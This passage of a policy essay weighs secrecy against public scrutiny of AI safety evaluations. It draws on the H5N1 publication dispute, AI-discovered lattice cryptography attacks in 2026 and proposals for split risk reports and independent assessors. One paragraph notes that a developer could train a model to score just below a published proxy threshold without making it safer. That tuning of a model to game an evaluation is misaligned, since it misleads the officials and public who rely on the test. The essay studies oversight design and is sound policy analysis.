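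SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. A valid federal secrecy law would normally override a state law, so developers should rarely have to break one to comply with the other.

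Classifying safety evidence would keep it from the people the law is meant to inform. If a developer redacted every hacking score because officials had classified the results, Californians would learn little more than that a test had taken place. Reporting incidents would be more difficult because most state emergency officials have no clearances. A developer could not lawfully send them the classified part of a report, even if the incident threatened a water plant in California.

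### The H5N1 influenza papers

The dispute over two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012 illustrates these arguments. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Two research groups with funding from the US National Institutes of Health showed that altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced mutations into the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combined a mutated H5N1 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic virus.

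Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Health officials could use the mutations described in the papers to watch for dangerous strains in poultry, but a skilled terrorist might use them to make such a strain. A transcript of a biological test on an AI model can pose the same problem, because someone may be able to learn how to cause harm from the same text that proves the danger.

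Classification was an obvious option because a presidential directive of 1985, known as NSDD-189, makes it the main way to restrict federally funded basic research on national security grounds. The US health secretary had also had the authority to classify information as Secret since 2001. But several facts made it a poor fit:

- The directive tells agencies to decide about classification before they award a grant, and the National Institutes of Health had funded the work as open research.
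- Journal editors and peer reviewers already had copies, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.
- Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, where a US classification would have had little force.
- Many of the health officials who needed the mutations worked in countries such as Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam, and could not have obtained US clearances.

The government asked for voluntary restraint instead. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Science* wanted the government to have a plan for giving those details to scientists with a good reason to see them. Officials had no working system by the following March. Export controls were one obstacle, because the exemption for published research does not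 cover details that a journal leaves out.

A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The authors then revised their papers and gave the board more information. Fouchier explained, for example, that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died from it. In late March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused this type of experiment, at first for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

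No known attack has used the papers. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because an attacker would also have needed a good laboratory and rare skills. The six dissenting votes show that well-informed people still disagreed after months of discussion.

Classification would have failed to keep the details secret, mainly because too many people already had them. It would also have kept them from people who could use them to detect an outbreak. But the episode doesn't fully support the critics of secrecy. The delay gave the board time to get better information, and some restriction might have been sensible if the government had been able to share the details with a limited group. Developers and governments can set up a system for sharing AI test results this way before they have an urgent result to share.

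### The encryption discoveries of 2026

A similar problem arose in late 2026 over the ability of AI models to find weaknesses in encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers about lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be very hard to solve even with quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a new method for solving some of these problems. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

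The cryptographers concluded that the attack was even less practical than existing attacks, which were already far from feasible. They described the scale of the computation as "galactic", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said that speculation about a much more serious discovery had built up for weeks and that there had been little reason to keep the result secret for so long. Publishing the details reassured people in this case.

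Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They gave no details but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the statement referred to Anthropic's papers. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but declined to name the companies behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

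The companies had apparently restricted their own work as well. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small, separate team was supposed to do any further work in close coordination with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this.

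None of these accounts mentions an official classifying the companies' discoveries, but that could happen if the separate team worked for the NSA instead of just keeping it informed.

The agencies also gave practical advice without revealing the discovery. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. Eight large technology companies supported the advice. People responsible for other systems could follow it too, but they could not judge how urgently they needed to act. In Anthropic's case, independent cryptographers were able to assess the urgency.

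### Dividing a risk report into six parts

Much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny disappears if different parts of a report can be treated differently. Executive Order 13526 already requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and, whenever practicable, to keep a small secret part separate, for example in an addendum. The order does not bind developers, but they can organize their own reports the same way.

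The table divides a report on the water plant model into six parts. The second column applies if the material meets the order's four conditions.

| Part | What officials could classify | What the developer could keep secret | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The pass mark on a classified benchmark | Internal warning levels that could reveal the next model's abilities | The level of risk at which the developer would delay or restrict a model |
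| Test method | Tasks based on intelligence | Prompts and software that took a lot of work to develop | The type of task, the number of attempts, and the time and tools allowed |
| Hazardous outputs | Attack steps that government testers recorded | The attack steps in its own transcripts | A general description of what the model achieved |
| Score | Results that would reveal a classified task | Results for experimental models it does not plan to release | The total score for a released model |
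| Safeguards | Intelligence about who is trying to defeat them | Filter settings, architecture and unrepaired weaknesses | The types of safeguard and how often they failed in tests |
| Decision to release | Secret intelligence that influenced it | Sales forecasts and launch plans | The decision, the people responsible and their reasons |

The hazardous outputs are the best candidates for classification because they are the most useful to an attacker and the least useful to a member of the public who wants to know whether the company acted responsibly. A developer should keep its own transcripts of these outputs secret even if no official can classify them. There is usually little reason to keep the threshold or the release decision secret, apart from specific details, and SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their thresholds.

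Publishing only the harmless parts of the evidence can still allow useful scrutiny. Suppose the developer's threshold is a success rate of 20%, and it releases the model after reporting that the model succeeded in 3 of 30 attacks, or 10%. An outside statistician could point out that with only 30 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 26%, so the test does not establish that the model is below the threshold. The statistician needs the number of attempts to find this problem, but not the attack steps.

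The division works less well if a secret part contradicts a published one. In the earlier example, the NSA's classified tasks gave a success rate of 45%, so the public report would badly mislead readers even though every number in it was correct. The agency could let the developer add that other tests gave a higher result, without giving the score or describing the tasks. If even this would reveal too much, the developer should at least not claim that its own test settled the question.

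Officials and developers also need to check what the published parts reveal together. A score for each type of equipment, a description of the tools and the date of a software patch might together identify an unrepaired flaw, even if none would alone. The rule on compilations lets officials classify some combinations, but rounding a number or withholding one detail until the flaw is repaired will often be enough.

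Developers have a reason to put embarrassing facts in the secret parts of a safety report, so an outside reviewer who can read the full report should check what was made public and what was kept secret. For every omission, the public version should state whether the reason is a trade secret, security, hazardous content or classification. A reader could then see, for example, that the company had withheld four pages of attack steps and one page about its filters, which is much more informative than a general reference to security and intellectual property.

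### Publishing thresholds and adding independent assessors

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a similar division for the government's own tests. She wants officials to publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep the assessment methods classified. There is a precedent in export controls, where the government has for decades published technical limits, such as encryption key length or computer performance, so that companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. It did not have to reveal how it assessed the dangers.

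The comparison has a weakness, because anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, but hacking ability has to be measured with a test. If the government announced that it would review any model that solved 50% of its classified tasks, a developer could not predict its model's score. Officials would need to publish a substitute, such as a set of unclassified tasks whose results roughly match those of the classified ones. Developers could then train a model to score just below the limit on the unclassified tasks, even if that did not make it less dangerous.

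The amount of computing power used in training is easier to measure, and a developer knows it in advance. But De Mooy warns that companies can stay under a computing limit, and that later training can add dangerous capabilities with little computing power. She therefore suggests using a public measure only as an initial screen, together with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks on important later changes. This compromise is sensible as long as officials can also request models that the screen misses. They could only request them, since participation is voluntary.

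De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the company could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to restrict it. Developers would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority. These rights would help a company that disagreed with the NSA, and most would not reveal any test tasks. Their value would depend on whether the government respected them. An export control order kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days during the summer, by De Mooy's count, and a voluntary framework would not by itself prevent another such order.

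For the public, she asks for yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, as well as prompt notice of any restriction. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, outsiders could probably guess which company some of the figures referred to. That might embarrass the company, but it would rarely help an attacker. De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, not the fact that a review happened, and publishing these figures fits that rule.

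The Federation of American Scientists proposes improving the classified tests by adding independent assessors. These would be federally funded research and development centres, which private organizations run mainly for government sponsors. The candidates are a MITRE national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres would check the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The US government approves cloud computing services in a similar way through its FedRAMP programme.

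The centres already have secure facilities and staff who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Accenture, by contrast, will review Anthropic while the two companies run a joint business. An extra assessment would add time and cost, though the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. To fit into a 30-day review, the centres would probably have to check the benchmark before a model arrived.

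The centres' independence from the government is more doubtful. All four work mainly for defence and intelligence sponsors, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. That centre's experts could find technical mistakes, but they might hesitate to criticise the agency that funds them. The Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory would be a better choice for checking the NSA's decisions, although they too depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

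Research centres would also do little for public scrutiny unless they could publish something. An assessor could write a classified report on the tasks and a short unclassified statement on whether the benchmark measured what the NSA claimed. The NSA could check the statement for secrets but should not be able to change the conclusion. If the agency blocked publication, the assessor should be able to take the dispute to an inspector general or Congress.

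De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations have early access to unreleased models, but the government has not published the criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organization does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the requirement it believed it had met. Publishing these criteria would not reveal any attack steps or test tasks.
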